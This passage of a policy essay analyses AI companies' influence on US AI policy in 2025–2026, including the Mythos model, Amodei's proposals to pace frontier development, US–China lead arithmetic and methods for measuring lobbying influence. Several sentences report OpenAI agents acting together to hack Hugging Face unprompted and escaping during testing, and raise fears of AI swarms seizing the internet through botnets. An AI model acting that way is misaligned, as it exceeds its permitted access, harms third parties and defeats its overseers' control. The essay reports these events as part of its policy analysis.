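Vance told reporters the same month that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", but Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* also quotes him as wanting to "regulate smartly". According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson warned that companies could use safety rules as a "moat" against competitors, but he still opened an investigation into several of them.

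A proposal from the summer of 2026 shows why people find the charge plausible. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* article, describes how Demis Hassabis of Google pitched an industry-funded body to set standards for AI, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk each told Trump they were worried about it, partly because it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up.

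But the episode was also successful lobbying against rules by three men who had businesses to protect and could telephone the president. Sacks had interests too. When he became Trump's adviser, ethics officials made his venture capital firm sell some of its AI investments but not all. Some of his colleagues privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, but they published no finding that he had. If having money at stake discredits Amodei's advice, it also discredits Sacks's and Huang's.

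The charge also does not fit Anthropic's behaviour well. The compulsory tests it asked for would apply to its own best models, as would the power to block dangerous releases that Amodei proposed. The company did not withdraw that proposal when the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June 2026. Anthropic spends money on politics, including on a group that backs candidates who want tighter AI rules, but a company that believed its own warnings would do that too.

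### What Mythos changed

Whatever the companies' motives, officials got some evidence in April 2026 that the models could be dangerous, when Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. According to another *Wall Street Journal* article, published by Mint as *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, Vance had a White House briefing on the latest models and then called the heads of the biggest AI companies. He told them that such systems could let attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments could not protect, and said, "We all need to work together on this."

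Vance had said in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025). *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) also quotes him as saying in that speech that safety concerns would not all "go out the window". He had considered AI important, comparing it with the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). Mythos changed his estimate of the danger but not his opinion of the companies. At the end of September he was still saying that he preferred working with them to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

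Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that Bessent's concern began when financial institutions warned him that advanced models might break into the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and private alternatives could not handle all its transfers if it failed. Bankers had worried about outages for years, and Mythos made the problem urgent. In April Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest banks. By early May Bessent described "a step change in the power of one large language model" and predicted that other companies would soon match it (Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*).

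Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also wanted more scrutiny. Kevin Hassett, who led the National Economic Council, went further in public and compared the review process they were considering to the one for new medicines. Officials spent months negotiating an order under which the government would examine new models at length. In May Sacks, who had left his post as chief AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a White House technology council, persuaded Trump in a last-minute call to drop it. Wiles and Bessent then talked Trump into signing a smaller version in June.

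The resulting review is voluntary. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the Commerce Department has used it for the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In July hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents frightened officials again by acting together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September Wiles, Bessent and others had been meeting almost daily to discuss possible safeguards, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael remained wary of anything that might slow the companies down.

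On 4 October Trump put the main camps on one committee, the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vance and Bessent, and it has 120 days to report (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). One of its leaders, Scott Kupor, told Curi that fixed rules would soon be out of date and that everyone agreed with the president that "we need to win". Bessent also wants to win, and in June he described his task as balancing safety with innovation so that America could keep its lead over China. Mythos made the danger harder for officials to deny, but it has not yet led to a binding federal rule on how companies test or release their models.

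### What persuaded the officials who believed

Bessent's concern did not depend on AGI being near, because the models of 2026 were already dangerous to banks. By September he was also worried about AI systems acting by themselves. He told CNBC that he and China's vice-premier had discussed a channel for AI incidents, so that the two governments could agree on the main risks. The risks he listed were uncontrolled agents, and people outside governments carrying out cyberattacks or obtaining biological weapons (Reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ*). But in October he told Axios that raising the alarm without offering solutions was not leadership (Stan 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

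Biden's adviser Ben Buchanan accepted short timelines more than a year before Mythos. He told Ezra Klein in an interview that extraordinarily capable AI would probably arrive during Trump's term, though he was less sure that it would be able to do almost everything a person can. His view seems to have come from his years of work on the subject.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is a clearer example of companies' forecasts reaching a public official. In May 2025 she told a budget conference that AI would approach human reasoning the next year, though officials had earlier expected this around 2050. When researchers asked for the Commission's evidence, it cited material that included public predictions by Amodei, Altman and Huang. A group of scientists then asked her to withdraw the claim. She had adopted the executives' dates, but this does not appear to have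 made Europe join a race to AGI.

Officials reacted more strongly to Mythos, which their own experts and the banks could examine. Anthropic had influence here too, since it chose how to present the model, and Amodei met Bessent and Wiles in April. But the National Security Agency and the CIA have taken part in some of the White House's evaluations of AI risks, so officials did not have to rely entirely on the company's claims.

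Chinese officials have disagreed in public as well. On 14 September 2026 China's spy chief warned that AI might endanger the Communist Party's control of the country, while the foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" in the American debate, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### The doubts after a year of stronger models

The events of 2026 do not settle whether AGI is near, partly because officials rarely say what they mean by it. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term for systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. OpenAI's charter uses an economic test. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so an American official who uses the new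 term may only be referring to a chatbot on a government website.

Krishnan's claim that events had disproved imminent AGI still looks hasty, since Mythos appeared eight months later. Some of Sacks's evidence also looks weaker now. In 2025 he wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check the results. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company asking them to. Sacks could answer that people had still given the agents the task they were working on. That is a fair defense of his claim about objectives, but not of his claim about supervision.

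His doubt that anyone would gain a decisive lead has held up much better. OpenAI said within weeks that it had a model with cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos, and Chinese models have stayed some months behind the American ones. Companies have begun using their best models to help train new ones, which is how a runaway lead is supposed to start. No company has gained such a lead, though it may be too early to expect one.

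The belief that the dangers are slight has fared worst. Sacks said Mythos was not an existential threat "as long as everyone does what they're supposed to do", meaning that organisations should use the same tools to find and fix their own weaknesses. A large bank can do that, but the small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that worried Vance mostly have few security staff, so they are the least likely to do so.

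His success on one question also weakens his answer to the other. If the leading models stay close together, no single company is likely to dominate, but other companies will soon match any dangerous ability that one of them develops. A Chinese developer that matched Mythos after the usual six to eight months would do so by the end of 2026. If it published the weights, as most big Chinese AI companies do, nobody could take them back.

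## Slowing down without losing the lead

A country that is ahead in AI can use some of its lead to make the technology safer. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if the United States were two years ahead of China when AI began to automate AI research, it could slow down and check that the new systems did what people wanted. With a two-month lead, it would have to rush. He called a two-year lead healthy, and thought that staying ahead of China and keeping control of AI were parts of the same plan.

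On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) publicly asked AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. By "pacing" he meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm it. His first reason was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

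He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 are worth studying, and he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

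1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators nearly the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

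Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, but Amodei attached a condition about China. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects could pull ahead.

### How much delay a lead can buy

The condition sets a strict limit. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its normal pace, while its rival carries on as before. Each month the rival makes a full month of progress and the leader makes only *s*, so the lead shrinks by 1 − *s*. It is gone after

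*T* = *L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months.

At that point the leader is (1 − *s*) × *T* months behind where it would have been at full speed, and this equals *L* for any value of *s*.

| Leader's pace | How long a six-month lead lasts | Total delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 months | 6 months |
| Nine-tenths speed | 60 months | 6 months |

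A gentle slowdown makes the lead last longer than a full pause does, but the total delay is the same, and the pace affects what researchers can do with it. A company that stops for six months can spend all of them studying its most advanced model, whereas one that runs at nine-tenths speed spreads the same six months over five years of steadily stronger models. If the most capable models are the most useful to study, as Amodei believes, the US should save its lead for the most dangerous stage, but nobody knows when that stage will begin.

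The American lead in 2026 was about six to eight months, but Amodei hopes for a delay of "a year or two". Using all of the lead would also leave the United States level with China, and he wants democracies to stay ahead. If they had to keep a margin of three months, a seven-month lead would allow a delay of only four months. Even the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic asked for in May would only just cover the delay he hopes for.

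Amodei also wants to widen the lead. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he thinks tighter limits on chips, action against smuggling and better security at AI companies could do this over the next three to five years. But he expects a dangerous swarm to be possible in six to 12 months, so most of the extra lead would come too late for that danger. It may not come at all, since Rhodium Group, in its December 2026 research note *Recursive Self-Denial*, expects Washington to take a middle path between enforcing its technology controls strictly and trading them away.

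Using AI to speed up AI research could lengthen the lead much sooner. If it made American companies three times as fast as Chinese ones, they would add six months to their lead in three months. But this is recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to slow down more than anything else, so the United States would be taking the risk first to gain time to study it.

Bauschard objects that "lead" is too vague to base a policy on, since a country can be ahead in benchmark scores and behind in robotics, factories or the everyday use of AI. This matters for slowing down, because the lead may be shortest in the most dangerous abilities. British government testers put one Chinese model only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

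### If China slows down too

So far the calculation has assumed that Chinese companies would keep their normal pace, but they might slow down too, because they learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers can save money by waiting to adopt methods until American companies have proved them and to buy training data until its price has fallen.

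The article relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute calculates that distillation lets China make up about half of that lead, leaving a gap of roughly six and a half months, close to what testers observe. The estimate is rough because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps. The article also suggests adding two months to the public gap, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before release.

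To include copying in the calculation, suppose that a fraction *c* of any American slowdown also slows China. The lead then shrinks by only (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*) a month, and the total delay becomes

*L* ÷ (1 − *c*).

If *c* is a half, a lead of six and a half months gives 13 months, enough for the lower end of Amodei's request. For the same lead to give two years, *c* would have to be almost three-quarters.

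Nobody has measured *c*, and it would probably change during a slowdown. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese ones would still have more than six months of American progress to copy, so they might hardly slow at first. Progress would get harder for them once they caught up and had nobody to follow. American companies would so lose much of their lead before they learned whether China depended on them as much as the article suggests.

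Anthropic says its new defences against copying seem to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. But Chinese companies that copied less would also slow down less when American ones did, so advocates of pacing can't count on both a longer lead and Chinese companies slowing down with American ones. By the institute's estimate, a 13-month lead with no copying allows about the same delay as a lead half as long with *c* at a half.

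One proposal for slowing down is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a large cut would shorten the lead less than one might expect. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the American advantage in computing power, halving American computing power would reduce that advantage from 16 times to eight times, but would shorten a 13-month lead only to about 10 months.

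Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules campaigners have proposed would reduce the American advantage in computing power by 1% or 2%. On the same logarithmic scale, that is a few days of lead.

Companies could instead keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. In ChinaTalk's example, if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might hardly change. Longer testing would protect the public from a dangerous release, but it isn't pacing, because companies' internal models would improve as fast as before. Nor would it help with a swarm that escaped during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

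### The reaction in September

Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but neither man promised to slow down.

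Other critics doubted that the industry should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might keep its competitors behind it. That is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic choose the pace, though it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

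On 14 September, Trump rejected a proposal that would have limited any AI slowdown to the size of the American lead. He called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His objection would be stronger if he had argued that the lead was too short to allow any slowdown, but he did not.

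Beijing was also hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern AI. The state-run *Global Times* said the essay was full of measures to contain China and called it a "Cold War playbook", which was a fair description of part of it. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes Amodei's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He wanted the Chinese government to help limit AI while the American government kept China behind.

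Amodei expected agreement with China to be difficult. Kumari reports that he listed several kinds of deal, including a ban on certain dangerous uses, shared tests, a global standards body and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thought a general limit on the pace of AI would be much harder, because each side would gain so much by cheating. Any deal would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that breaking it would not give a country a decisive military advantage.

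### The dialogue and the accord

Within three weeks, the two governments and the companies had agreed to less demanding versions of two of the steps. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced on 25 September that the United States and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the talks an AI dialogue. Bessent had already discussed an incident channel with China's vice-premier, so the essay is unlikely to have been the source of the idea. The channel could stop either government from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other, but it would not slow AI development.

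On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, companies that sign it agree to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it in court. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the hotline and wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord does not limit the speed of development, as his plan was meant to do.

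### Six weeks and 14 days

The second essay appeared on 30 November. Amodei asked Congress for risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and safety standards that companies would have to meet before going further. Under the speed limit, the most original of these proposals, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model that was much more capable than its predecessors to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait, which would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next.

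Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The company stopped the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the top American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another, and China is seldom more than a year behind them.

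In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland tried to estimate how much these measures would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and based the estimate on its model of how AI research might become automated.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
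|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, at every stage | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, at every stage | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. He assumed the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every improvement to an AI model. He estimated that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

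By these estimates, the United States could adopt the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose and still keep its lead, even if China does not slow down at all. The delay would last two to five months and the estimated lead is six to eight, so there is a strong argument for adopting it without waiting for Beijing. But the delay would be less than half of the year or two that Amodei asked for in September. Lifland welcomed it as a first step but wanted a longer delay. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so the United States should pause AI research now and try hard to negotiate with China.

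The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. In September he had compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei to a passenger who suggests slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the suggested speed from 50 to 85. Six more generations of models would add up to 84 days of waiting. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently outlawing superintelligent AI.

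Anthropic's competitors at home are also closer behind it than the Chinese companies are. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If Anthropic is three months ahead of Google and slows down alone, it can delay by at most three months before Google passes it, and the world gains nothing if Google then reaches the dangerous level first. Amodei hopes that customers and recruits will reward companies for being careful, and that others will then copy them. This may work for testing and evaluators, but slowing down gives competitors a direct commercial advantage. Pacing therefore needs a law or an agreement between the companies much more than his other proposals do.

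### Did talk of a race make the request harder to grant?

The companies had spent years telling Washington that it must not fall behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had cited the danger of a Chinese victory to argue against safety regulation. Amodei's language was more careful, but in May 2026 Anthropic was still asking for a much longer lead. When Amodei asked for a slowdown four months later, Trump could refuse in language the industry had made familiar to the public.

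Amodei's own proposal shows the same effect. He accepts that China must not get ahead, so he can ask only for as much delay as the lead allows, which is much less than the year or two he hopes for.

The race talk seems to have made little difference in Washington. Many opponents of pacing had objections unrelated to China. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) mainly attacked state control and rules that protect big companies, and warned that an international agreement would let foreign governments restrict American speech. It also noted that OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over dangers that now look exaggerated. Sacks had made the argument about protecting big companies since 2025. Trump had opposed AI regulation since the start of his term, and had trade and business reasons of his own.

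Years of hearing about the race did not persuade the public that speed was essential, either. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found in early October that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports that "too fast" was the majority view in every party. Altman had told senators in 2025 that requiring approval before releases would be disastrous, but 16 months later he endorsed pacing, despite his earlier warnings about China.

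The race may even have helped Amodei make his request. Because he promised that democracies would stay ahead, he could propose a slowdown to officials who would have dismissed a call to stop. NDTV noted that he and Trump agreed on the need to keep China from catching up. They disagreed about whether the United States could do that while slowing down, and estimates such as Lifland's could help settle the question.

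The damage was probably greater in Beijing, whose cooperation Amodei needs if he wants a delay longer than the American lead. But years of talk are hard to blame for that, since the chip controls had been in force for almost four years and his essay itself asked for more of them. Despite the damage, the two governments agreed on the incident channel 13 days after he published it.

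## How to measure the companies' influence

When Trump published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's own submission. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes this statement in a collection of tributes. A few days before the plan's release, a coalition of more than 90 groups complained, in a press release on the AI Now Institute's website, that it "is written by Big Tech interests". Anthropic could compare the published plan with its requests, but a resemblance between the two does not show that one caused the other.

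A company has influenced a government only if the government did something it would not have done without the company's advocacy. The size of that difference is the company's counterfactual influence. Researchers cannot see what the government would have done otherwise, so they have to estimate this influence from indirect evidence.

### From a meeting to a decision

Companies can influence officials at five levels:

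- **Access:** officials meet the company's people or read what they write.
- **Agenda-setting:** officials take up a subject that they would otherwise have left alone.
- **Shared vocabulary:** officials describe the subject in the company's terms.
- **Changed belief:** officials come to think that something is true, such as that AGI is near.
- **Changed decision:** the government acts differently as a result.

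Success at one level of influence often does not lead to success at the next. Amodei had access to officials in December 2025, but Trump still allowed the H200 sales days later. Schmidt set an agenda when his talk led Brett Guthrie to hold a hearing. Ursula von der Leyen changed her forecast to match the executives' dates, but Europe does not seem to have changed its policy. Governments can also change their decisions without changing their beliefs. Trump could want a quarter of the proceeds from Nvidia's sales whether or not he accepted Huang's theory about Chinese programmers.

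Amodei has claimed little success in changing beliefs. In his June 2026 essay he wrote that for years it was hard to convince most policymakers that anything but a hands-off approach made sense. He attributed their new openness to clear evidence of the risks, early signs of AI's economic effects and a public backlash. His account is useful evidence because executives have more reason to exaggerate their influence than to play it down. But it also suits Amodei to say that events have proved him right.

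### What the money shows

American companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. 2025 is the last full year on record, because companies don't file their final reports for 2026 until January 2027. The figures below are rounded.

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Political money |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26 million | $65 million planned for state elections, as reported in February 2026 |
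| Nvidia | $5 million | $1 million for Trump's 2025 inauguration |
| OpenAI | $3 million | $25 million to a pro-Trump group from its president, Greg Brockman, personally |
| Anthropic | $3 million | $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safety rules |

Nvidia and OpenAI have increased their lobbying fastest. By July 2025 Nvidia had spent 388% more than in the same period of 2024, and OpenAI 44% more, according to figures from the campaign group Issue One in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI action plan raises concerns over people's rights amid regulatory rollback*. Other companies hire AI lobbyists too. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by the consumer group Public Citizen titled "One in four federal lobbyists now work on AI".

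Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are also the main backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict AI regulation. Anthropic's $20 million went to its opponents. The total would measure how much the industry cares about AI policy, but not how far it has pushed policy in any direction, since the two sides' spending partly offsets.

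Lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but not how much it spent on each, so nobody can use them to check Senator Banks's claim that Nvidia spent $5 million fighting the Gain AI Act. That sum is close to all the lobbying spending Nvidia reported for the year. People who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a company do not have to register as lobbyists, which exempts most chief executives. Essays, podcasts and grants to think tanks also mostly go unreported.

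Researchers can also miss lobbying that companies did report. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, found that eight large technology companies lobbied on 401 bills and resolutions in 2024, of which 84 concerned AI. It counted a bill as concerning AI only if the title mentioned AI, algorithms or deepfakes. By this method, Palantir, which sells AI to the armed forces, did no lobbying on AI. The method would also exclude the annual defence bill, though Congress fought over chip exports in that bill in 2025 and 2026.

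Even perfect spending records would be a poor guide to results. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed 98 issues in Washington. Policy had not changed on most of them after four years. Having more money gave a side only a small advantage, and defending existing policy gave it a much larger one. This second advantage helps explain why Nvidia could stop the Gain AI Act, and why Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk could help stop an industry standards body with a few conversations. Amodei's compulsory tests need Congress to pass something new, which is harder, so if he and Huang succeeded equally often, Amodei would probably be the more influential.

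### Scoring requests against the Action Plan

Preference attainment measures influence by comparing what a group asked for with what the government decided. The Action Plan is a convenient case because the White House asked the public for ideas in February 2025 and published 10,068 replies before it finished the plan.

For *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka read 45 of these replies closely and used a Google language model to sort all of them by outlook. They found that companies mostly wanted light regulation and American leadership, while civil society groups emphasised trust, accountability and copyright. Anthropic was unusual among the companies in stressing safety. The paper appeared a month before the plan, so it shows what respondents asked for but not whether they influenced the plan. Its "National Security Hawk" label may also mislead, because the researchers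 told the model to apply it to any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition. The White House had asked for comments under an order about sustaining American dominance, so some respondents may only have been repeating the language of the request.

*AI in every home*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the 755 replies from organisations with the finished plan. The IAPP's analysts found that the White House had granted common requests for investment in energy, data centres and AI education, but had left out privacy law, copyright and safeguards for high-risk uses. The plan also made a priority of action against "woke AI", which few organisations had requested, and went further on export controls than most had asked.

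Dinesh compared company submissions with the plan in five areas and found that they closely matched in four: limits on state regulation, testing of models, support for open models, and faster permits for data centres. The exception was enforcing chip controls, where Google, OpenAI and Meta had wanted looser rules. He argued that the similarities "should not be attributed to coincidence", because the law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies when agencies write binding regulations, and the plan is only advisory. Agencies can also reject a comment after considering it.

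His section on open models makes a more common mistake. He thought Meta had probably influenced the plan heavily because no other leading AI company had discussed the subject. But IBM had, as Carvão and colleagues report, and so had the US Chamber of Commerce. Three research and advocacy groups also wanted the United States to stay at the frontier of open models, according to Just Security's *US AI Action Plan*. Vance had publicly recommended open source as an answer to political bias in AI in March 2024, before he was a candidate for vice-president. Meta may still have helped, but a researcher who looks only at large companies will give them credit for what other people wanted too.

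The table illustrates how much this can matter by scoring five of OpenAI's requests from March 2025, with one point for a request granted and half a point for a partial success. The last column is an illustrative guess at the score OpenAI would have got if it had never written to the White House.

| OpenAI's request | What the administration did by July 2025 | Score | Score without OpenAI (guess) |
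|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when funding it | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Left it out of the plan | 0 | 0.1 |
| Environmental exemptions for data centres | Adopted the idea | 1 | 0.9 |
| More countries in the top tier for chip exports | Withdrew the whole tier system | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faster government use of AI | Adopted the idea | 1 | 0.9 |
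| **Total** | | **3 of 5** | **2.7 of 5** |

OpenAI scores 60%, but if the guesses are right, its submission added only 0.3 of a point, or 6% of the maximum. Most of the score comes from causes that affected both sides. Data centres were short of electricity, which gave OpenAI a reason to ask for exemptions and the White House a reason to grant them. Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office, nearly two months before OpenAI made its submission. In 2024, Biden had told national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

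A researcher who scores each company separately can also count the same government decision several times. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all asked for faster permits, so one decision to speed them up would count as six successes.

The scores depend on judgement. A stricter marker could give OpenAI nothing for chips, since the administration did not adopt the tiers OpenAI proposed, and a more generous one could give it a full point, since most countries ended up with easier access than OpenAI had requested. This difference alone would move the total from 50% to 70%. The plan gave OpenAI nothing on copyright, but Trump said in his speech introducing it that enforcement should not get in the way of innovation.

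If the companies influenced the administration, it was most likely on relief from state laws, because the administration could easily have left the matter alone. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, the White House still looked for another way to discourage such laws. But OpenAI was not the only possible influence. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had promoted a moratorium in 2024, and Amazon and Google used the same consultation to ask for federal law to override state laws.

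When a government adopts a company's request, an unusual request is better evidence of influence than a common one. Dinesh found that Meta had asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centres, and the plan directed officials to explore one. A general dislike of red tape would not by itself have led officials to that particular permit, so somebody in the industry probably gave them the idea, though it need not have been Meta.

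Companies' public requests may also differ from what they want. Interviews and press reports collected by Wei, Ezell and colleagues in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* suggest that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. If so, a government that refuses a company's public request for rules may be giving it what it wanted. A government may also promise something in a plan before it can deliver it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that the government had made progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations but was still working on delivery in energy, infrastructure, purchasing and exports.

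### When officials and companies use the same words

Researchers can look for influence more precisely through text reuse, by checking whether phrases from a company's submission appear in a later government document. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of American rulemaking, used a language model to match comments with changes in the final rules, and reports that agencies take up the wording of the claims people send them. Organised campaigns make matching harder because thousands of people may submit the same template, and a phrase from it could have reached the agency through any of them.

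An agency's citation of a comment is weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the comment had not changed the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court, and they often cite well-funded groups whose suggestions they have rejected.

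Tran and colleagues also studied 2,664 comments on AI policy submitted to 40 federal consultations. Businesses cited less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did in comments of the same length. This counts against the idea that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material, at least in public. The records do not include private briefings, where companies can describe models that nobody outside has seen.

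Companies can also borrow the government's wording. OpenAI's submission used Trump's phrase "global dominance", and four months later the White House printed his call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" at the front of the Action Plan. Software that compared only the submission and the plan would report a match, although the words came from Trump in both cases. Researchers need to find the earliest use of a phrase before they count it as evidence of a company's influence.

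Suppose they have done that, and the company did use the phrase first. Bayes' rule shows how much the match should change their minds. Say they started with a 30% belief that the company had influenced the document. They think an official would use the phrase 40% of the time if the company had influenced it and 20% of the time otherwise. These inputs are illustrative. The new probability is

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.12 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 46%.

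So a phrase that is twice as likely to appear if the company had influence leaves the probability of influence close to 50%. Three independent phrases of the same strength would raise it to about 77%, and it would take five to pass 90%. The independence condition is hard to meet. If all five came from one briefing paper that a think tank sent to both the company and the White House, they would count as one piece of evidence, and might not be evidence of the company's influence at all.

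### Asking people, and following one decision

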